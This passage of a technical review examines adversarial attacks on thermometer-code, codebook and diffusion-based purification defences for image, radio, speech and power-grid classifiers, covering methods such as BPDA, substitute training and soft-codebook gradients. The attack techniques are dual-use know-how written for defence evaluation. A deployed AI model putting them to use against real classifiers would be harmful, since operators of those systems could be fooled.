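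*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026), which examines thermometer codes in networks built from lookup tables, warns that closely spaced thresholds can make a network more sensitive to attack. Some of these networks space their thresholds evenly, while another, BTHOWeN, fits them to the data with a Gaussian rule. For example, suppose that nine thresholds divide a normal distribution into ten equally likely levels. Near the mean, the thresholds are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart, and a perturbation of up to 0.1 standard deviations can push 56% of points across a threshold. If the thresholds are instead spaced evenly, half a standard deviation apart, the same perturbation can push 39% of points across one.

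The limits of the range can come from the training data or from each incoming series. Limits fixed from the training data offer some protection against a large change at a single point, because everything above the top of the range gets the same code. If the system instead rescales each series by its own minimum and maximum, one altered point can affect all the others, which would be a flaw in a defence meant to handle one-point changes. For example, raising the highest point by a tenth of the range divides every rescaled value by 1.1. In an evenly spread series with ten levels, about 45% of the unaltered points would then drop a level.

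### Success and defeat on images

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) proposed the code as a defence for image classifiers. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, had earlier argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, so that many small changes add up. The thermometer code is meant to break this linearity. An ordinary first layer multiplies a pixel value x by a weight w, so its response wx changes at a constant rate. With a thermometer code, the layer has a separate weight vᵢ for each bit. Its response to 0.37 is v₁ + v₂ + v₃, and raising the value past 0.4 adds v₄, which may be large, zero or negative. The response is therefore a step function, and the network can learn the size of each step separately.

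Buckman and colleagues reported that accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on clean images did not fall.

The higher CIFAR-10 figure came from combining the code with adversarial training. Both the training and the test used logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), an attack that Buckman and colleagues designed because ordinary gradient steps don't work on discrete codes. LS-PGA replaces the choice of a level for each pixel with a weighted mixture of the levels within the perturbation budget. It adjusts the weights by gradient ascent and gradually forces each mixture towards a single level.

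A test in the original paper already suggested that LS-PGA was too weak. Images computed to fool a different network, with adversarial training but no thermometer code, reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%. LS-PGA, with full access to the defended model, reduced it only to about 80%. Athalye and colleagues took this difference as a sign of gradient masking.

Their own attack used BPDA, with a ramp in place of each bit in the backward pass:

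τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The ramp is zero up to the threshold and then rises with the value. Rounding any positive result up to 1 gives the original bit. (The paper prints "floor", which would round every bit down to zero.) For a pixel at 0.37, the first three ramps are rising and the others are flat. The attacker therefore estimates the effect of brightening the pixel by adding up the loss gradients for the first three bits, even though the fourth is the one that would change. This estimate is crude for any single pixel, but it was good enough over many pixels and steps.

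The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | LS-PGA | PGD, with BPDA for the code |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer code alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer code and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | not applicable | 47% |

Even at half the budget, the model with the code alone kept only 1% of its accuracy on attacked images, no measurable improvement on an ordinary network. The model that combined the code with adversarial training kept 30%, but this is not evidence that the code helps, because adversarial training without the code did better. Athalye and colleagues attribute the combined model's poorer result to its training against LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, which left it unable to resist a stronger one.

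The size of the budget may also have made the code less effective. If a thermometer code has 16 levels, a change of 0.031 is half the width of a level, which is enough to push almost any pixel across a threshold.

An attacker does not need to know that the model uses a thermometer code. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked such a model using only its logits, the raw scores it gives to each class. They added random noise of several strengths to the images they wanted to perturb, put them through the defended model and recorded the scores. They then trained an ordinary network to reproduce those scores, computed perturbations on that network, and checked them against the defended model as they went. The noise helps against a thermometer code because it can push pixels across thresholds, and the scores change only when a pixel crosses one. The substitute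 network learns a smooth approximation of this stepped response, which gives the attacker gradients to follow.

Hashemi and colleagues' attack, which used the model's confidence scores, succeeded on CIFAR-10 with small perturbations. Two existing black-box attacks that did not use these scores made the tested defences look safer than they were. An IoT service that returns a confidence score for each class might therefore give an attacker enough information to fool its model, even if it keeps the model secret.

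Discrete codes that a network learns from data have the same weakness on images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) tests tokenizers, which turn an image into a sequence of entries from a learned list. Across four sets of classification and retrieval tasks, average accuracy with an ordinary tokenizer fell from 77.3% to 4.0% when the attacker could change each pixel by 2 of 255 brightness levels, and to 0.6% at 4 levels. Adversarial fine-tuning of the tokenizer raised accuracy under these attacks to as much as 55.3% and 40.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 68.1%. The tokenizer produced discrete codes both before and after fine-tuning, so the protection came from the fine-tuning.

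### What the sensor test can show

Yang and colleagues put a decoder after the thermometer code, but this probably doesn't help the defence. Buckman and colleagues wanted the classifier to receive the bits so that it could learn a separate response to each level. In the sensor pipeline, the encoder receives the bits, and the classifier gets an ordinary series that resembles the original as closely as possible. The classifier's first layer therefore multiplies measurements by weights again. A closer reconstruction undoes more of the stepped encoding that was supposed to provide the protection.

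Unlike the code, the decoder can use neighbouring points. If a smooth signal stays near 0.35 and one point jumps to the next level, a decoder trained on smooth signals could detect and remove the jump. It would have much more trouble with a shift that affects a whole stretch. Suppose a signal rises by 0.01 at each time step and an attacker raises all of it by 0.02. The code changes only because the signal crosses each threshold two steps early. A genuine signal that was 0.02 higher would produce the same bits, so the decoder could not tell the two apart. An attacker who knows about the decoder would look for shifts of this kind.

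FGSM is a poor way to find them. If an attacker applies it to the whole pipeline with exact gradients, it does nothing. The thermometer code is flat between thresholds, so the gradient with respect to the input is zero, and the formula becomes

x′ = x + ε · sign(0) = x

If the perturbation is zero, the "attacked" series is identical to the clean one, and the defended model keeps all its clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues found only partial resistance, so their perturbations were presumably not zero. They may have computed the perturbations on a classifier without the thermometer code, which would make the attack defence-unaware. FGSM with a differentiable substitute for the code would have been adaptive, but still limited to one step.

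One step is often not enough even without a defence. On the UCR archive, the iterative BIM did more damage than the single-step FGSM to an undefended residual network. A thermometer code makes a single step even less reliable, because the attacker has to guess from one gradient which points to push over a threshold. With an iterative attack, the attacker can check which bits have flipped and adjust the rest.

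In *A Method for Resisting Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification Model*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to reject perturbed series. On UCR data, it detected 97% of those produced by FGSM and BIM. As with a purifier, an attacker can try to fool the detector and the classifier together. Hashemi and colleagues did this to two image detectors by including the detector's response in the search for a perturbation.

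The 2021 result is therefore best read as an upper limit on robustness. After encoding and reconstruction, some one-step FGSM perturbations no longer changed the label, but others still did, and a competent iterative attack should find at least as many that succeed.

The attacks needed for a harder test already existed. The thermometer code is the only step in the pipeline without a usable gradient, because the encoder, decoder and ResNet are all differentiable. An attacker could run PGD on the whole pipeline, using Athalye and colleagues' ramps to approximate the code's gradient. A simpler attack would treat everything before the ResNet as the identity when computing gradients. Running both attacks on the same test series, with and without the decoder, would show whether reconstruction adds any protection to thermometer coding, which gave almost no protection on images.

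## Radio signals: from autoencoders to a discrete codebook

A thermometer code rounds each measurement by a fixed rule, whereas a purifier can learn a codebook, a short list of typical patterns, and rebuild the whole series from those patterns. A perturbation then affects the classifier only if it changes which patterns the purifier picks. Researchers at Rowan University tested this on radio signals, placing the purifier in front of a network that identifies how a transmitter encodes its data.

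### Modulation and two-channel data

A radio transmitter sends bits by varying a carrier wave, and its modulation is the rule for how the bits change the wave. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) switches the wave between two opposite phases, so each symbol, or step of the signal, carries one bit. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four phases, so each symbol carries two bits. Quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM) varies amplitude and phase together, and 32-QAM has 32 combinations, enough for five bits per symbol. An automatic modulation classifier identifies the modulation from a short recording without decoding the message. Spectrum monitoring requires this because the type of signal received is often unknown.

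A receiver removes the carrier and stores each sample as two numbers, the in-phase component I and the quadrature component Q:

I = A cos φ, Q = A sin φ

Here A is the wave's amplitude and φ is its phase. Each sample has an I value and a Q value, so a recording of 1,024 samples is a time series with two channels and 2,048 numbers. On a plot of Q against I, the symbols of a QPSK signal lie near four points, and those of a 32-QAM signal lie near 32 points.

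### Pre-training the classifier as an autoencoder

*Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues, 2019) considers a jammer that transmits only when it detects BPSK. Many preambles and acknowledgements use BPSK, and corrupting them ruins the whole packet. The transmitter can protect itself with a perturbation that makes the jammer's classifier classify BPSK as QPSK. The transmitter is therefore the attacker, and a defence helps the jammer. The perturbation is limited because the transmitter's own receiver must still decode the message with about the usual error rate.

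Their defence uses an autoencoder to set the classifier's starting weights. They trained the autoencoder to reproduce radio signals, with an encoder built from the same layers as the classifier and narrowing from 2,048 values to 256. They then copied the encoder's weights into the classifier. They hoped that layers trained to compress signals would respond mainly to the signals' prominent features. Perturbed signals still go straight into the classifier, without the autoencoder cleaning them first.

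The test used four modulations and FGSM with ε = 0.1. The attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier by 30% or more on average, and the pre-trained one lost less. Because there is no purifier, an attack computed from the classifier's weights takes the whole defence into account, so the usual doubt about missing gradients doesn't apply. The test's weakness is that FGSM takes only one step.

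Pre-training also made attacks harder to detect from the classifier's outputs. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues used a standard statistical test to compare the output probabilities for 50 clean and 50 perturbed signals. The test separated the two groups for the ordinary classifier, with p-values near zero, but not for the pre-trained one, where the p-value was 0.16 for QPSK and 0.5 for 8-PSK. A system that relied on such a detector would lose some of its protection by adding the defence.

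### Rebuilding a signal from 64 codewords

Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda (2025), in *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space*, did put a purifier in front of the classifier. It is a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), an autoencoder whose code is a list of entries from a learned codebook. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, compared a purifier of this kind with other models. A signal passes through it in three steps:

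1. The encoder, a stack of convolutional layers, turns the 2 × 1,024 numbers into 64 rows of 512.
2. The quantiser replaces each row with one of 128 codewords, which are also 512 numbers long. Only the 64 codeword indices pass through the bottleneck.
3. The decoder looks up the 64 codewords and turns them into a new signal of 2 × 1,024 numbers.

The encoder's output has 32,768 numbers, sixteen times as many as the signal, so only the quantiser restricts the representation. Judging by the layer sizes, each row holds the values of one feature across the whole recording. If so, a perturbation anywhere in the recording can influence all 64 choices.

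Most quantisers pick the nearest codeword. Garuso and colleagues instead draw one at random, favouring those close by. If zⱼ is the encoder's row j and eₖ is codeword k, the probability of choosing k is

P(k | zⱼ) = exp(−‖zⱼ − eₖ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖zⱼ − eₘ‖²)

(Both papers print only the numerator; the division makes the probabilities add up to one.) Suppose three codewords lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 from a row and the rest are too far away to matter. The quantiser picks them with probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%, so the same signal can produce a different code each time. Garuso and colleagues chose randomness to stop the model from settling on a few codewords during training, and they also reset codewords that it rarely used.

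### What training rewards

The training loss has four parts:

- Reconstruction loss: the mean squared difference between the signal and its reconstruction.
- Commitment loss: Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − F(eₖ)‖², where k is the codeword chosen for row j and F means that training treats the value as fixed. It moves the encoder's output towards the chosen codewords.
- Quantisation loss: Σⱼ ‖F(zⱼ) − eₖ‖². It has the same value as the commitment loss but moves the codewords towards the encoder's output.
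- KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence: a measure of how far the probabilities P(k | zⱼ) are from uniform, with 1/128 for every codeword.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic add them up as

L = L_rec + β (L_commit + L_quant + KL), with β = 0.01

In bits, the KL term for one row is 7 − H, where 7 is log₂ 128 and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the choice. In the example with three codewords, H is 0.93 bits, so the penalty is 6.07 bits. The penalty is the full 7 bits for a certain choice and zero for a uniformly random choice from the whole codebook. The term therefore pushes the quantiser towards less certain choices, so that each index carries less information about the signal, though the push is gentle with β at 0.01.

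A random choice of codeword has no ordinary gradient, so Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic train with the Gumbel-Softmax method, which replaces the single codeword with a randomly weighted mixture of codewords. The mixture approaches a single codeword as a setting called the temperature falls. Gradients can pass through the mixture to the encoder, which is useful both for training and to an attacker.

### The information-bottleneck argument

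The case for this loss comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for choosing a representation Z of an input X that helps to predict a target Y:

maximise I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about another. The goal is a Z that keeps only what predicts the target, ideally discarding any perturbation.

Neither quantity is easy to compute, so training uses bounds. I(Z; Y) is at least the average of log q(y | z) plus a constant, where q is the model's prediction of the target. I(Z; X) is at most the average KL divergence between the code's distribution for each signal, p(z | x), and any fixed reference distribution r(z), because this average is smallest when r(z) is the true overall distribution of codes, p(z). With a uniform r, this bound is the KL term in the loss. Lowering the prediction error and the KL term together therefore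 raises a lower bound on the objective.

The argument fits a classifier best, because a classifier's target is the label. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic built what they call a vector-quantised classifier. It has the same encoder and quantiser design as the VQ-VAE, but replaces the decoder with a classification head and the reconstruction loss with the classification error.

The VQ-VAE's target is the signal itself, so Y = X and the objective becomes (1 − β) · I(Z; X). This rewards keeping more information but does not distinguish the features that identify a modulation from the rest. What the VQ-VAE discards depends on the size of its code and on the reconstruction loss, which favours large features.

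Even with labels, an information bottleneck does not guarantee robustness. It limits the average information kept about ordinary signals, whereas an attacker looks for an unusual input. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on a problem with two inputs. The sign of the first input always gives the correct label, and its size ranges up to 10. The sign of the second is correct 90% of the time, and its size is at most 1. A perfect bottleneck would use only the first input, which an attacker can rarely push across zero. The trained model used both, and changing the second input by 1 was enough to cause errors.

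Korshunova and colleagues also retested bottleneck classifiers that earlier researchers had found robust. On handwritten digits, the models did well under FGSM even at a budget of 0.5, a sign of gradient masking because that budget is large enough to turn every image plain grey. Under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.2, accuracy fell to zero as the number of random restarts increased. These models had continuous codes, so the results don't settle the question for codebooks, but they show that an information-bottleneck model can do well against a weak attack without being robust.

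The added decoder may also introduce risks. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that transmit only the information needed for a task. It finds that bottlenecks give some resilience to attacks on the task, but that relying on generative models creates new vulnerabilities.

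### What 448 bits can hold

The VQ-VAE compresses heavily. A recording has 1,024 samples in two channels, and at 32 bits per number it takes up

1,024 × 2 × 32 = 65,536 bits

The code has 64 indices, and each needs 7 bits to specify one of 128 codewords:

64 × 7 = 448 bits

The ratio of about 146 to 1 compares storage formats, and the 32-bit figure overstates how much information a signal contains. The size of the message is a more useful comparison. For most modulations, the 2025 recordings have two samples per symbol, so each recording contains 512 symbols, which encode random bits. A recording carries 1,024 bits with 4-ASK, which uses four amplitudes, and 2,560 bits with 32-QAM.

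A random message of 1,024 bits cannot fit into 448 bits, so for most of these modulations the decoder can produce a signal of the right type but can't reproduce the actual sequence of symbols. A modulation classifier only needs the type, so its accuracy can stay high, but a receiver would lose much of the data. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic suggest that parts of a cellular network could exchange the codes to save bandwidth, but this would not work where a later part has to recover the message.

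Losing the message probably helps the defence against an unaware attacker, because the perturbation is computed for one particular waveform and the decoder regenerates most of that waveform before it reaches the classifier. An attacker who knows about the purifier would instead try to change which codewords it selects. The 448 bits still allow 2⁴⁴⁸ different reconstructions, so many wrong ones remain possible.

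### The tests and their budget

Both studies used simulated signals with six modulations: 4-ASK and 8-PAM, which vary amplitude; 16-PSK, which varies phase; 32-QAM; 2-FSK, which switches between two frequencies; and OFDM, which spreads data over many carriers. The signals had little noise and no distortion from travelling through the air, which matches the papers' scenario of an attacker who alters stored recordings or data moving between components of a base station. The results don't show how well the purifier would work with ordinary reception, where the decoder might mistake interference for a feature of the signal.

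Garuso and colleagues give the standard deviation of their training signals as 0.25, so a budget of ε = 0.1 is 0.4 standard deviations, four times the usual budget in the UCR tests. A perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere has 16% of the signal's power, or 8 decibels less than the signal. At ε = 0.2, it has 64% of the signal's power, although Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe this strength as barely perceptible.

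Besides FGSM and PGD, the 2025 study included a version of FGSM that preserves phase. It perturbs I and Q as usual, then combines the new amplitude with the original phase. For example, a sample with I = 0.3 and Q = 0.4 has an amplitude of 0.5. If FGSM moves it to (0.4, 0.3), the amplitude is still 0.5, and restoring the phase undoes the attack. If FGSM instead moves it to (0.4, 0.5), the amplitude rises to 0.64 and the final sample is (0.38, 0.51). Q has then changed by 0.11, slightly more than the stated budget.

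Garuso and colleagues expected this attack to harm amplitude modulations most, but at ε = 0.3 the VQ-VAE restored the correct labels for those modulations and failed on 16-PSK, 32-QAM and OFDM. Under ordinary PGD at the same strength, only 2-FSK was still classified correctly. They regard 0.3 as unrealistic because the perturbation is then stronger than the signal, but these results show that the defence eventually fails, as it should in a sound test.

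### Results at a budget of 0.1

In the 2026 study, the plain classifier was 100% accurate on clean signals, and the classifier with the built-in codebook was 99.47% accurate. The table shows accuracy under attack and which model's weights the attack used. The VAE (variational autoencoder) is the continuous counterpart of the VQ-VAE.

| Defence | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Weights attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
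| None | not given | about 33% | plain classifier |
| VAE before the classifier | 84% | 54% | plain classifier |
| VQ-VAE before the classifier | above 95% | above 95% | plain classifier |
| Codebook inside the classifier | above 90% | about 90% | classifier with codebook |

The VQ-VAE's figures are for what Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic call small to medium perturbations, which appears to include 0.1.

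The VAE and the VQ-VAE were tested against the same kind of attack, so their results show that the VQ-VAE removes this kind of perturbation much better. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic credit the discrete code, but the reason is less clear because they describe the VAE as having a matching design. If its code is the same size as the VQ-VAE's encoder output, it has 32,768 continuous numbers and barely restricts the signal. The VQ-VAE may have done better because it compresses the signal far more, and a continuous autoencoder with a much smaller code would be a fairer comparison.

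Changes in the codes also don't explain the results. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic counted the codeword indices that appeared under attack but not in the clean signal's code, and adjusted the count for the quantiser's randomness. The codes changed less in the classifier with the codebook than in the VQ-VAE, yet the VQ-VAE was more accurate. The 2025 study shows why such counts can mislead. Under the phase-preserving attack at ε = 0.3, fewer of the 64 positions changed for 2-FSK than for any other modulation, but those that did tended to switch to codewords outside the clean signal's code, and the classifier still usually recognised 2-FSK. Unusual codewords may be more useful for detecting an attack than for predicting its success.

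### Whose gradients the attacks used

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe all their attacks as white-box, but the VQ-VAE's weights θ appear in none of their attack equations. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss J(π, x, y), where π is the plain classifier's weights. For attacks on the classifier with the codebook, that classifier's weights φ replace π.

Garuso and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that they generated the perturbed signals against the classifier, then passed those same signals through the VQ-VAE. The 2026 paper also describes a signal that is attacked before it enters the purifier. The figure above 95% therefore appears to come from a defence-unaware attack.

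The codebook classifier faced a harder test because its quantiser was part of the model under attack. Its 90% and the VQ-VAE's 95% therefore come from different tests, and the five-point gap is no reason to prefer the VQ-VAE. Two further experiments would make them comparable. One would test the codebook classifier on perturbations computed on the plain classifier, as was done with the VQ-VAE, and the other would attack the VQ-VAE and its classifier as a single pipeline.

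The 90% may be too high. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic don't specify how they computed the gradient through the random choice of codewords, or whether they averaged it over several draws. The result is still more informative than the VQ-VAE's, since the attack at least accounted for the codebook.

The abstract of the master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness in Signal Classification Through Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck* (Garuso, 2026) reports that both designs also outperformed their rivals on handwritten digits. It lists "adaptive methods" among the attacks but does not define the term or give accuracies for them. These could be attacks that differentiate through the VQ-VAE, or attacks that only adjust their own settings as they run.

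### Getting a gradient past a codebook

An adaptive attack on the VQ-VAE needs a substitute for the quantiser's missing gradient (BPDA) and an average over its random draws (EOT). Research on speech shows that the choice of substitute can determine whether such an attack succeeds.

Neural audio codecs compress sound with several codebooks in sequence, each of which encodes what the previous ones left over. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests three codecs placed in front of speech recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, which had a word error rate of 5.3% on clean speech. PGD against Whisper alone, with a budget of 0.001, raised the error rate to 38.5%, and passing the attacked speech through the codec EnCodec reduced it to 10.5%.

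They then attacked the codec and recogniser together, treating the codec as the identity function when computing gradients. Although this attack had five times the budget, the error rate with EnCodec was only 7.1%, which suggests that this gradient approximation was poor.

Their better attack uses a soft choice of codeword. For an encoder output r, it replaces the nearest codeword with a weighted average of all of them, and the weight of codeword k is

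wₖ = exp(−‖r − eₖ‖² / τ) / Σₘ exp(−‖r − eₘ‖² / τ)

During the attack, the temperature τ falls from about 1 to 0.1, so the average moves closer to a single codeword. The final test uses the real codec. Prescott and colleagues found that this attack caused much higher error rates with few or a moderate number of codebooks. It also largely removed the advantage that a moderate number had shown under unaware attack. *Trade-offs between capacity and robustness in neural audio codecs* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, had reported in its abstract that the codecs' gains persisted under adaptive attacks.

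The geometry of the codebook helps to explain why the identity does badly. Which codeword is nearest depends only on the component of r that lies along the differences between codewords. The radio VQ-VAE has 128 codewords, so those differences span at most 127 of the 512 dimensions of a row. Movement in the other 385 or more dimensions can't affect the choice, because it changes every squared distance equally. The identity passes back a gradient in all 512 dimensions, so an attack that follows it may use much of its perturbation budget on movement that has no effect on the quantiser's output. The derivative of the soft average is 2/τ times the covariance matrix of the codewords under the weights wₖ. It therefore contains only directions that can affect the choice, and gives most weight to the differences between likely codewords.

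This method suits the radio VQ-VAE particularly well because, at τ = 1, the weights equal the probabilities with which its quantiser draws codewords. Its training code also already contains a similar mixture in the Gumbel-Softmax step. An adaptive attack could use the real quantiser in the forward pass, with fresh draws each time, and the derivative of the soft average in the backward pass to carry the gradient from the decoder to the encoder.

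Replacing the entire VQ-VAE with the identity function would be simpler but probably much weaker, because a 448-bit code cannot closely reproduce most of these signals.

### Whether random codewords protect

Some of the quantiser's randomness could provide real protection rather than just hinder the attack. *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023) builds on a theorem about random quantisers in front of image classifiers. Let m be the classifier's margin, the probability it gives the correct label minus the highest probability it gives a wrong one. Let D be the KL divergence, in nats, between the quantiser's output distributions for the clean and perturbed inputs. If m²/2 exceeds D, a majority vote over enough random runs will almost certainly give the correct label.

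For the radio VQ-VAE, this condition would be strict. The margin is at most 1, so D must stay below 0.5. Because the 64 draws are independent, their divergences add up, so the average per row must be less than 0.008. If a row had two equally likely codewords, the attacker could shift their probabilities by only about six percentage points before the row's divergence reached that average. The condition would also have to hold for every perturbation within the budget. Garuso and colleagues measured how codes changed only under the attacks they ran, so their results don't establish such a limit.

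Dong and Mao's own experiments need similar caution. They quantised small patches of photographs from CIFAR-10 and tested the result with PGD. As the attack budget rose from 2 to 16 brightness levels, accuracy in their best configuration fell only from 74% to 62%, while that of three adversarially trained networks fell from 71–74% to 22–32%. Such a small drop over an eightfold increase in budget is a warning sign of gradient masking, although the quantiser may really be that much better.

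### Other reconstruction defences for radio

Other groups have tried to rebuild radio signals before classifying them. *Collaborative VQMAE* (Zhang, Song and Wang, 2025) combines a codebook with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of its input. It recovers perturbed signals in the space of codes. *A Reconstruction-Based Defense Framework for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (Hong, Song and colleagues, 2026) is designed to restore both the features that identify a signal and its physical consistency.

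*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises both approaches and proposes a one-step denoiser instead. It argues that codebook methods may fail under strong attacks because quantisation errors carry over into the reconstruction. It also argues that methods such as Hong and colleagues' mostly make local changes to a signal and do too little to model what clean signals look like overall. The first criticism is plausible for a code as small as the VQ-VAE's, where a single wrong codeword may alter a feature along the whole recording.

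Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks*, restrict the code without a codebook. Their autoencoder uses a threshold to detect abnormal features, then keeps only the strongest features. "Blind" means that the defender does not know the attack in advance, not that the attacker is unaware of the defence. This method is easier to attack than a codebook because gradients still pass through every feature it keeps.

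Zheng and colleagues report 82.1% accuracy for a convolutional network and 83.2% for a transformer under targeted white-box attacks, on signals with 12 modulations and simulated fading. Removing the autoencoder under strong attacks lowered accuracy by only 4.02% and 2.36%, respectively. Most of the reported accuracy may therefore come from the classifiers, or the attacks may be too weak to defeat them without the autoencoder.

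## Power-grid measurements: adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

A diffusion purifier adds random noise to the input, then uses a neural network to remove it. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. Unlike a codebook purifier, it has no fixed list of patterns. In *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models*, Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) tested such a purifier on measurements from the United States electricity grid. It worked much better than conventional filters, but the attacks in the test targeted only the classifier, not the purifier.

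### Labelling events on the grid

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) is a sensor that measures voltage and current on a transmission grid at the same times as units at other sites. Protective relays detect most voltage and frequency events but can miss other events, such as oscillations. A classifier that labels each event from PMU data helps operators choose the right response.

The data come from 41 units across the Western Interconnection, the grid of the western United States. Each window lasts 12 seconds and records active power, reactive power, voltage magnitude and frequency 30 times a second. One window therefore holds 360 × 41 × 4 = 59,040 numbers. Of the 2,468 labelled windows, 594 show normal operation, 624 voltage events, 666 frequency events and 584 oscillations. A fifth of them, about 494, form the test set.

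The classifier is a version of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The classifier first sorts the units so that those with strongly correlated readings are adjacent, because convolutions combine neighbouring values. Its training also controls how much information about the input reaches the last hidden layer.

Cheng, Yamashita and Yu, from the same group, had already attacked this classifier in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models*. They found that the sorting and the extra training term made it somewhat harder to fool. To misclassify half of the western windows, DeepFool needed perturbations with an average 2-norm of 5.17, compared with 3.05 for a plain ResNet-50. Both are tiny compared with the 2-norm of a whole window, which is 242.98 for one window in that study. This is the square root of 59,040, the number of values in the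 window, so the values have a root mean square of one, as standardised data would. On this scale, a change of 0.05 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model has a forward process, which gradually turns data into noise, and a backward process, which turns noise into data. Each forward step shrinks the series slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

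xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · (fresh noise)

The small number βₜ sets the amount of noise at step t. If the data have a variance of one, the result does too, because (1 − βₜ) + βₜ = 1. The steps also combine into a single formula. Let ᾱₜ be the product of (1 − β₁), (1 − β₂) and so on up to (1 − βₜ). Then

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original series and ε is standard Gaussian noise, drawn once. This allows a program to jump straight to any step.

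The backward process needs a neural network, ε_θ, to estimate the noise. Each training example starts with a real series, a random step t and random noise ε, from which the formula above gives xₜ. The network receives xₜ and t, and training reduces the squared difference between its output and ε. Training requires no event labels or examples of attacks.

An estimate of the noise, ε̂ = ε_θ(xₜ, t), also gives an estimate of the clean series:

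x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

At high noise levels, many clean series could have produced the same xₜ, and the network's best estimate is a blurred average of them. The backward process therefore moves to a slightly lower noise level and estimates again. This procedure generates a new series when it starts from pure noise. A purifier instead adds a limited amount of noise to the actual input and runs the same procedure from there, so most of the original event remains.

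### The purifier step by step

Cheng and colleagues' model has T = 20 noise levels, and the purifier goes up to level 4. It then returns in three steps:

1. Draw a noise value for each of the 59,040 numbers in the window. Together they form ε.
2. Jump to level 4: x₄ = √ᾱ₄ · x + √(1 − ᾱ₄) · ε.
3. Divide the way back into three equal steps, with stops at 4, 8/3, 4/3 and 0.
4. At the current stop t, run the noise estimator and compute the clean estimate x̂.
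5. Add a smaller amount of the estimated noise to reach the next stop s: xₛ = x̂ + √(1 − ᾱₛ) · ε̂.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until s = 0. No noise goes back in at that point, so x̂ is the purified window.

The noise levels are defined only at whole steps, and the paper doesn't specify how to round 8/3 and 4/3. Rounding to the nearest step gives stops at 4, 3, 1 and 0.

The return uses DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which can skip noise levels and adds no new random noise. The standard formula, which Liu and Wei give, also multiplies x̂ by √ᾱₛ in step 5, but leaving out that factor changes the result by less than 0.2% at these noise levels. Most of the speed comes from adding noise only up to level 4. Skipping levels saves only one step, since an ordinary return from level 4 would take four steps instead of three.

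Cheng and colleagues describe both adding and removing noise as deterministic, but step 1 draws random noise, so the same window can produce a different output on each run. That single draw determines the rest of the run.

### How much noise to add

The noise schedule rises linearly from β₁ = 0.0001 to β₂₀ = 0.02. The first four values are about 0.0001, 0.0011, 0.0022 and 0.0032, so

ᾱ₄ ≈ 0.9999 × 0.9989 × 0.9978 × 0.9968 ≈ 0.9933

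The signal is thus multiplied by √0.9933 ≈ 0.997, and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.0067 ≈ 0.082.

| Level | Signal multiplied by | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.976 | 0.217 |
| 20 | 0.904 | 0.428 |

Even at level 20, most of the signal remains. Training never reaches pure noise, so this model could not generate realistic windows from it, but purification does not require this.

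FGSM, BIM and PGD use an attack size of 0.05. The paper's formula applies this limit to the 2-norm of the perturbation, but FGSM changes every reading by 0.05, which gives a 2-norm of about 12.1. The limit must therefore apply to each reading separately. At level 4, the typical noise in a reading is about 1.6 times the largest change these attacks can make to it.

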